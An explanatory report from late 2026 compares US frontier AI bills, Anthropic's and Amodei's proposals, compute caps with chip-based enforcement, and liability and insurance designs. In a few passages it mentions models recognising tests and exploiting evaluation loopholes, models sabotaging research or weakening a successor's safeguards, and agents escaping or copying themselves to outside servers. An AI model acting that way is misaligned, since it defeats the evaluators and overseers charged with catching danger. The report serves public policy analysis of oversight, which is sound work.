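Early US measures required less than approval. The 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties, and California and New York passed disclosure laws. Stronger proposals returned in 2026. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft the same month and turned it into the FRONTIER Act in July. After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems that summer, sponsors became bolder and published two further proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act in November and December.

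### SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the two with the revised FRONTIER Act and find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who examines a model and in what happens if nobody objects. The table includes Anthropic's October draft for comparison.

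| Proposal | Who examines the model | What a release requires | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Government evaluators placed inside the company | Meeting safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | The government, by withholding approval |
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | The developer's own decision, unless an order forbids it | The commerce secretary |
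| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The developer's own decision, unless a court forbids it | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Of these, Hashim and colleagues describe only MONITOR as a full licensing regime. They consider SAFE the strongest, however, because the government itself would test models before both internal use and release. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

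The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. It defines a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^26 operations, and adds duties as the developer gets bigger. The July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, places the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which have gross revenues above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. A start-up that trained a model of the same size would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, but would not need an independent verifier. This spares small companies a large expense, but it also means that a model equally dangerous to outsiders can get less checking because its developer has less money.

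Under that version, a developer that neglects its reporting or verification duties would pay up to $1 million per violation per day. One that defies an emergency order would pay up to $10 million, and wilful defiance would be a crime. SAFE also has civil penalties and what the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

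SAFE's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues see this delay as the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed the bill in June 2027, routine testing would begin around December 2028, after developers had released several more generations of models. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but supporters of the bill argue that the danger is urgent, so they have to hope the emergency powers are enough until then.

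None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER's July version would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a revision that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, so SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

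Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but a Republican president can still veto what they pass.

Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing AI companies as well as their products. Under her framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller companies would need one from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter would give the government influence over a company between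 model releases. It would also let politicians decide which companies may exist, which is close to what Verdon fears.

### Anthropic's narrower power

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would make a model much harder to block, because a federal judge would have to agree that the risk was imminent and exceeded $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has done that much harm. A preventive power has to be used before the harm occurs, so this alone is not an objection, and critics worry more about the bill's procedure.

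According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the bill would have a judge decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model, and neither could state legislatures or courts on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought the bill would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

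Evaluators could certify themselves, without meeting any federal standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had recognised this danger four months earlier. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic's June framework proposed to rate evaluators and assign them to developers so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

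One argument for involving a judge is that a government with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it against a company it dislikes. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June, and Hashim himself reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious administration. FRONTIER also provides for judges, but it lets the secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. The difference is important in an emergency, because under Anthropic's draft the model would keep running until the judge ruled.

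Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei went considerably further on 30 November. In *Part 2*, he proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI give the details:

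1. Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as at release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, following a defined procedure.
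3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before the developer could use it to help build its successor, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to limits on compute, but he proposes no specific levels.

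The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. If each new model immediately helped to train the next, a hidden flaw could pass through several generations before anyone found it. A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used this way gives people time to study it. The wait also limits the pace to four to six generations a year, however fast the AI systems work. Enforcing the wait may be difficult, because an inspector would have to distinguish safety work from capability work, and the same improvement to a training method can serve both.

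Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants developers to remain liable for carelessness even when they comply with it. He rejects the view that liability alone could be enough. His position differs from Verdon's and from Anthropic's October draft, which would have replaced some state laws.

Some people who consider AI more dangerous than Amodei does object to the principles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him about liability and state laws, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he doubts that the first two principles would be effective. The leading developers already write risk assessments and test their models before release, and he thinks a company could follow the letter of such a rule without becoming safer. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according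 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop such AI first.

### One model from assessment to appeal

The July version of FRONTIER sets out a procedure that runs from the first assessment to the courts. Suppose a developer, Northfield, has revenues of $8 billion and has spent $14 billion on AI in three years. It trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 35 trillion tokens. The training takes about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, so the model is a frontier model and Northfield is a very large developer.

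Northfield must already have published a framework that sets out which risks the company considers catastrophic, how it protects the model's weights, and how it decides on internal use and release. It has also hired a licensed verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time. Northfield assesses the model and finds that it is good at attacking the software that runs power stations. The company trains it to refuse such requests and plans to release it in May. Northfield's engineers are already using the model, as FRONTIER allows, whereas SAFE would have required government evaluators to test it first.

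The verifier has to judge whether Northfield has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard allows some catastrophic risk if the benefits are large, and two honest verifiers might easily disagree about whether a model meets it. In this case, the verifier finds that rewording a request gets past the model's refusals. It decides that the danger is imminent, so it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

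The secretary can then issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding. Northfield normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The order must include the reasons for it and what Northfield must do to have it lifted. It expires after 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. If a final order immediately followed a provisional one, the two would keep Northfield's model off the market for up to 135 days.

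Northfield disagrees and asks for an expedited hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order. If Northfield loses, it can go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court. If it ignored the final order for the full 90 days, a single continuing violation could cost it $900 million. Instead, it builds a filter that blocks the reworded requests, the verifier confirms that it works, and the secretary has to lift the order.

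If the verifier had needed another two months to find the flaw, FRONTIER would have allowed Northfield to sell the model in the meantime, and MONITOR would not have. The secretary's power under FRONTIER also depends on the danger being imminent. A model that might quietly weaken its successor's safeguards could be very dangerous without ever creating an emergency. A licensing authority could refuse such a model more easily.

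### How much the tests have to catch

Every version of this approval procedure depends on someone finding a model's faults. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

In the earlier example, a perfect test prevents $500 million of expected harm at a cost of $200 million. A test that catches the fault half the time prevents $250 million and is still worth its cost. If the model usually recognises the test, and evaluators catch the fault only one time in ten, the test prevents $50 million, a quarter of its cost. It might also do harm if customers took the approval as proof of safety and dropped their own precautions. For a harm such as permanent loss of control, any figure for the damage would be arbitrary, and even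 a weak test might be worthwhile.

The institutions that would run the tests are also unfinished. OpenAI published a plan for federal oversight eight days before Anthropic's June framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan covered the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the risk thresholds or the organisations that would assess models. Lawmakers who want an authority to approve models will have to develop most of these themselves.

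Embedding evaluators in AI companies partly addresses the problem that some models recognise when they are being tested. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can watch a model during ordinary use, read its overnight logs and talk to the engineers who trained it. A model that behaves well during a two-day examination would also have to behave well through thousands of routine tasks. However, Mowshowitz reports that the companies which promised evaluators employee-like access have so far given them less, partly to protect intellectual property.

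## Proposals to cap the compute used to build AI

Some critics think that nobody can yet test a model well enough to certify it as safe, even with better access for evaluators. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, criticised Amodei's principles on these grounds the day he published them. According to Common Dreams, they argued that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. Judging models one by one might then leave developers taking the same risks "but now with a stamp of approval".

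People who share this view often want to limit computation instead, because a regulator can count chips and measure electricity without knowing what the model can do, which even its developer may not know. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed 10,000 H100 chips for 84 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site uses 14 megawatts day and night, enough for more than 10,000 American homes, and the local utility has a record of how much power the developer bought.

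The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, develops this argument in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Verdon conceded that a few companies control the supply of these chips. Aguirre sees this concentration as an opportunity because a government could enforce a limit through those companies.

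A cap on compute slows the growth of AI capabilities but does not make models aligned. A model trained under a cap can still lie about a test result or help a criminal, although it will probably be less capable of serious harm than a larger one. A cap mainly provides time, and it helps only if researchers use that time to learn how to make stronger models safe. It also holds back harmless and useful models.

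### What each proposal would limit

Some proposals limit the compute used to build a single model, and others limit how a company divides its chips between serving customers and research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, sets out several options of the second kind.

| Proposal | What it limits | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
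| Draft treaty for a global cap | Training compute per model | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; safety duties from 10^21 | No human-level AI until countries can control it |
| Draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Training compute per model | Maximum of 10^24 FLOP | No superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe |
| Keep the Future Human | Compute behind any model output, and the speed of computation | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second, both adjustable | A backstop against superintelligence that spares existing models |
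| Rising cap | Training compute per model | Up 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, about 1.58 times | Slow, predictable growth |
| California's recommendations | Share of a company's compute that goes to AI-run AI research | For the state to set if the risk becomes unacceptable | Slower recursive self-improvement |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth in capabilities | For the regulator to set | Capability is closer to the danger than compute is |
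| Lifland and colleagues | Compute shares, or the age of models used for AI research | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety work; or models at least 9 months old | Less research that makes models more capable |

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a compute cap. The compute thresholds in European, Californian and New York law are not caps.

### Ceilings on a single model

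The draft treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations. To see what that allows, suppose a developer follows a common rule of thumb and trains on 20 tokens per parameter. The usual formula then becomes

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the largest such model has about 91 billion parameters and trains on 1.8 trillion tokens. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half speed would finish training it in just over two days. The training compute of the 400-billion-parameter model is 36 times the limit. The treaty would ban possession and use as well as training, so the model's owner would have to switch it off.

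A ceiling this low would therefore take away products that people already use. Its supporters accept the loss because they do not know where the danger begins and want to stop well short of it. MIRI, which chose the same maximum, expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything) to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Under the draft treaty, an international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely. The parties would also review both levels every year, since better algorithms let developers do more with less compute.

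The duties that start at 10^21 operations would affect far more people than the ban. A single server with eight H100 chips passes that level in about three days. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, the run costs about $700. A university group could easily have to document its safeguards and show that outsiders could not steal its model.

Aguirre's limit of 10^27 is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. By the same rule of thumb, it allows a model with 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion training tokens. He set the limit above the compute used to train any AI system at the time, so that existing products would still be allowed. He would adjust it as evidence about scaling improved.

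He can set the limit so high because he does not rely on it alone. He concedes that a compute cap is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, would probably not prevent artificial general intelligence powerful enough to disrupt society. For systems below the cap, he relies on licences and on strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not careless. Strict liability would apply to systems that are at once very capable, very autonomous and very general. A developer could escape it by proving that its system lacked one of these properties or was safe and controllable.

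Aguirre's second limit caps how fast a finished system can run. If only training were capped, a company could run its model on more and more chips, until the model did more work per hour than any human overseer could follow. His limit of 10^20 operations per second is roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100 chips.

A cap can also rise on a schedule. If it rises by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it grows by about 58% annually, doubling every 18 months and increasing tenfold in five years. Suppose the cap and the largest training run both start at 10^26 operations, and that developers would otherwise quadruple their largest runs every year. After five years, the cap would be 10^27, while an unrestricted run would use about 10^29, roughly a hundred times more.

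The rising cap avoids a sudden jump in model size. If a government froze training compute at 10^26 operations for five years while companies kept buying chips, the first model after the freeze could be a thousand times larger than anything evaluators had seen. Under the rising cap, each year's largest model is only modestly bigger than the last. But the cap rises on a fixed schedule, regardless of what those models do. Unless somebody had the power to stop the increase, the limit would rise by 58% even after a year in which a model had escaped its developer's control.

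### California and research done by AI

California's government has come closest to adopting a cap. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI rules. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies worked with four outside experts, and Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November. The recommendations include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

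Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that under the cap, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could limit that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. A company could still train a very large model for its customers, but it could not use most of its chips to run AI agents designing the next one.

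Wiblin points out that the law would have to define AI research so that companies could not avoid the law by relabelling their work. This will be difficult. For example, if an AI agent rewrites the software that schedules jobs in a data centre, customers get faster answers and the next training run gets cheaper. The company would want to count that work as customer service, and an auditor might have trouble proving otherwise.

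None of these proposals is law, and the cap may be dropped during drafting. The legislature returns on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed the proposals on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdowns, but Wiblin notes that he did not mention the cap. Companies could also challenge the resulting laws in court, for instance by claiming that California was regulating activity outside its borders.

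Timing is another problem, because an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Wiblin thinks AI systems could be doing essentially all the work of building their successors as early as the summer of 2027, which would make the law too late. Lawmakers could pass an urgency measure that applied immediately, but it would need two-thirds of both houses. Laws passed in a special session need only a simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin's forecast is at the early end, but even someone who doubts it might want the reporting rules in force sooner, since a cap depends on accurate figures.

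The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track how far AI is building AI but would not limit it, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Representative Ro Khanna plans to go further by seeking to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

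### The AI Futures Project's options

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. In August, Lifland and colleagues published tentative options for pacing it within the United States, ordered from the easiest to enforce to those they think would work best.

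The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. The government could require companies to use all their compute for inference, running finished models for outside customers. With no chips left for research, a company could not train a successor. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until a rule that allows training to resume is ready.

After the pause, companies might have to give at least 70% of their compute to customers and at least 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. A company with 500,000 H100 chips would have at most 25,000 for private research and training. At half their peak speed, these would take about 94 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. If the company had previously used half its chips for such work, the same run would have taken about nine days.

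The requirement to publish means inspectors don't have to distinguish safety work from capability work, which they would have to do under Amodei's plan. An auditor only has to check that the company published what those chips produced. The company has little reason to hide capability research there, because its rivals could read it. A company that has to sell 70% of its compute may also need to cut its prices, so customers would get more use out of today's models but wait longer for the next ones.

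Limiting research to a share of the company's compute still lets the research grow, because if the company bought ten times as many chips, it could do ten times as much research with its 5%. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure what frontier models can do and reduce the shares if capabilities grow too fast. This requires some of the testing that a cap was supposed to avoid, although measuring the overall pace of progress is easier than certifying that one model is safe.

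An alternative to fixed shares is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If each model helps to build the next, this allows at most four generations in three years, while Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days allows 12 to 18. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called Amodei's waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams. A longer wait also delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own goals.

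What Lifland and colleagues would ideally like is a limit on risk itself, which independent assessors would estimate for each company. Their example is less than 1% existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers) per month. That sounds strict, but a company that ran a 1% risk every month would have an 11% chance of causing such a catastrophe within a year:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11

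A risk limit would reward companies for choosing safer methods. A company might accept an algorithm that needed ten times more compute if it lowered the assessed risk, whereas a compute cap would discourage that choice. But two assessors could easily disagree on whether the risk was 0.5% or 5%, and Lifland and colleagues admit that such a subjective system is more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. The system also depends on the kind of judgement that their colleagues Westover and Sheffield think nobody can yet make reliably.

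All these options would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers learn partly from American models, by training on their outputs or stealing them, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. That is plausible for a company that copies American models, but a Chinese laboratory with its own ideas and enough chips would still catch up. Lifland and colleagues want the domestic rules to become part of an international agreement as early as possible.

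### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, however little compute it took. If a new algorithm made superintelligence possible with 10^23 operations, the Act would still prohibit it, even though a cap of 10^24 operations would allow it.

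Superintelligence is difficult to define in law. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. A court might well decide that some models already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks, but that none exceed them across most domains. The wording could therefore determine whether the law closed existing businesses or only prevented future ones.

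Someone also has to recognise a superintelligent system before it is finished, which requires a kind of test that supporters of a cap say nobody has. The bill partly addresses this with a temporary pause based on an input, the amount of compute used in training. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained on more than 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold is the same, but an American developer would have to stop there.

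The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up rules and a review process. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would then need permits. The department could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed. The bill would therefore start with something close to a compute cap and become a licensing regime, and its ban on superintelligence would apply throughout.

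Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and it was still in committee in November.

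Sanders also proposed a U.S. Senate bill in March 2026 that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. This would limit the total supply of computing power, but a developer could still use all its existing chips for one enormous training run. According to Landes, voters approved about 33 local restrictions on data centres in November, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These measures may slow construction, but few were designed to control what AI can do.

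### Enforcing a cap, from chips to penalties

A government that adopted a cap would first need to know who has the chips. A registry would record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and again when it changes hands. Under the draft treaty's looser version, countries would report how much advanced hardware they have and where the large concentrations are. A general registry remains a proposal. The United States has export controls on advanced chips, and some members of Congress want stricter ones, but export controls do not reliably show where a chip ends up. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, helped to supply restricted chips to China.

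Next, developers and data centres would report how they use the hardware. Aguirre would require reports on every model that exceeds 10^25 operations in total, or 10^18 per second. The reports would begin as good-faith quarterly estimates and later become figures backed by cryptographic proof. The EU's notification duty already covers part of this, as did the 2023 US executive order before it was revoked. California's quarterly breakdown is only a recommendation so far.

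Reports can be false, so Aguirre would also build controls into the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key that its owner could not read, and would use it to sign messages. A regulator could then do several things:

- Meter the chip. It would run only while it had a valid allowance. An H100 with an allowance of 10^21 operations, running at half speed, would stop after about 23 days unless the regulator renewed it.
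- Check its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed message within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the station that sent the request. Several stations could narrow this down.
- Limit its connections. If a chip can communicate only with chips on an approved list, nobody can secretly join thousands of them into a cluster large enough for a frontier model.
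- Verify a training run. The chips could produce proof of the code, data and amount of compute that went into a model.

Some of the technology is already in everyday use. Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and Intel and IBM sell hardware with features they switch on later for a fee. Aguirre thinks the relevant AI chips already have what a first version would need. But using these features to enforce a national or global compute cap is still a proposal, and an attacker with a government's resources would try much harder than a phone thief to break them.

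Whoever controls the allowances could also shut down a company's or country's computing for reasons unrelated to safety. Aguirre admits that his system resembles nationalising computation, though he considers this safer than governments taking over the most powerful AI. He suggests that chips might require signatures from several authorities, such as three out of five, so that no single authority could misuse the power. This partly answers Verdon's fear of concentrated control, provided the authorities are independent of each other.

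The system would also reach more people over time. Aguirre estimates that the reporting level of 10^18 operations per second is equivalent to about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $5 million when he wrote. If the cost of the same performance falls by 30% a year, as he reports it has in the past, a cluster at that level would cost about $840,000 five years later, which many ordinary businesses could afford.

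Inspectors would then compare the reports with what happens inside the company. Lifland and colleagues would give outside auditors extensive access to check how a company divides its compute. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the head of the new department would have complete access to data centres and software. The European Commission already has some inspection powers, and California has recently passed laws on independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, but none of these inspectors has a cap to enforce yet.

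Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's experts suggest letting the state assign evaluations to auditors, much as Anthropic's June framework proposed.

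The EU can fine a provider for breaking its duties, but no penalties exist for exceeding a cap. The Sanders-Casar bill would provide for up to 20 years in prison, which its sponsors compare to the terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The department could also disconnect a dangerous model from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

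The threat of prison can deter an executive, but not a government that wants to break an international cap. Under the draft treaty, a country could withdraw with six months' notice. If it had 10,000 H100 chips, it could then train a model ten times over the ceiling in 23 days. The other parties would have those six months to persuade it to stay. They could still block the training after it left if the chips needed a signature that the country could not produce alone.

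## Designs that combine markets and public rules

A compute cap stops a developer at a fixed amount of computation, whether or not the model would have hurt anyone. Some economists and lawyers would rather have the state put a price on harm, or specify the result it wants, and let companies find the cheapest way to comply. They agree with Verdon that developers know more about their own systems than a regulator does, and with his opponents that a company will spend little on preventing harm it never has to pay for.

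The four main designs that combine markets and public rules are liability, compulsory insurance, licensed private auditors, and taxes or tradable permits. Under each, somebody still has to judge how dangerous a model is. Courts do this after harm has occurred, insurers and auditors do it beforehand for a fee, and a government that sets a tax has to do it itself.

### Liability and the company that cannot pay

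Liability requires the least of the state because lawmakers don't need to know which precautions work. They make the developer pay for damage, and the developer works out which precautions cost less than the damage they would prevent. Verdon's argument depends on this mechanism.

The effect of liability on developers depends heavily on the legal standard. Under negligence, a victim must show that the developer took too little care. In theory, a developer has taken enough care once another dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that, in practice, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If all the leading developers skip the same test, none of them looks negligent. Strict liability removes that defence, so a developer has a reason to run a test that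 its rivals skip.

Strict liability still cannot make a company pay more than it has, which is one of the arguments for approval. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in the 1980s as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance. The expected savings are:

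Society: 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion
Developer: 0.5% × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

The developer therefore does not take the precaution. Higher damages would not change its decision, because it can lose at most $50 billion. The precaution would be worth its cost to the developer only if it had at least $400 billion to lose.

Trout mentions one complication, which is that money a company spends on precautions is money its victims can no longer collect, so precautions effectively cost less for a company facing bankruptcy. In the example, the developer would have $48 billion left to lose after paying for the precaution, which raises its saving from $0.25 billion to $0.26 billion. The effect matters when accidents are likely but hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

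Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that companies with little to lose take less care. How far this applies to AI companies depends on the size of the claim. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a bill of $20 billion, while many start-ups probably could not. Investors have since valued the leading start-ups much more highly, but a valuation reflects expected profits rather than money set aside for victims, and a disaster that led to such claims would probably destroy much of that value.

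### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. For example, if an AI agent copied itself to outside servers and did $100 million of damage before anyone stopped it, the court would order the developer to pay the victims $100 million, plus a sum for the much larger disaster that the same conduct could have caused.

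In the example, the developer could never pay $950 billion of the $1 trillion. At a 1% chance, this unpaid part amounts to $9.5 billion of expected harm. Suppose the same fault has a 25% chance of causing a near miss instead. The punitive award should then be

$9.5 billion ÷ 0.25 = $38 billion

The developer can just about afford this. If the precaution halves the chances of a near miss and of the catastrophe, it now saves the developer about $5 billion, the same as it saves society, so the developer buys it.

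The remedy works less well for faults that give little warning. If the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the award would have to be $190 billion, of which the court could collect at most $50 billion. The precaution would then save the developer about $1.5 billion, so the developer would again decline to take it. Awards this large also give a company a strong reason to conceal near misses, or to fix whatever makes them visible without fixing the underlying fault.

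Courts would also have difficulty, because a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability and cost of something that did not happen. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The award in the example is 380 times the compensation. Lawmakers would probably have to authorise such awards explicitly, and companies would challenge them.

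### What an insurer could add

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for risk every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the insurer can see how careful each developer is, safer developers pay lower premiums. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company takes less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Trout asks when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but says the company did not fund the research.

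Trout sets two conditions. The company's incentives must be wrong in a way that an insurer could correct, and the insurer must have the means and the motive to correct them.

Frontier AI meets the first condition mainly for large accidents that harm third parties. Trout's example is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He argues that developers spend too little on preventing such accidents, partly because rivals can copy the results of expensive safety research. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and whoever builds the most powerful agents fastest probably underestimates the danger most. An insurer has no product to launch and has usually seen other industries make similar mistakes. Trout sees much less for insurers to correct in small failures that annoy customers, because developers already lose business over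 them.

Trout used to treat the judgment-proof problem as the main reason to require insurance, but he changed his mind after looking at how much cover companies can buy. He puts the limit at about $20 billion per company. In the earlier example, a fair premium for that much cover would be 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, and the precaution would halve the premium. The developer would save that $100 million as well as the $250 million it saved before, which is still far less than the precaution's $2 billion cost. The insurer has only $100 million to gain from the precaution, so it would not insist on it either. It would insist on cheaper measures, such as better protection against theft of the model's weights, if they reduced its expected losses by more than they cost to arrange.

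Insurers make this effort much more in some industries than in others. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations regularly and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Car insurers paid for crash tests long before the US government ran its own, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. But some cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who keep damaging information out of court, which reduces the insurer's losses without making anyone safer.

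From such cases, Trout concludes that insurers prevent most harm when they:

- cover a few large companies, which they can afford to inspect closely;
- specialise in one industry, or belong to the companies they insure (a mutual);
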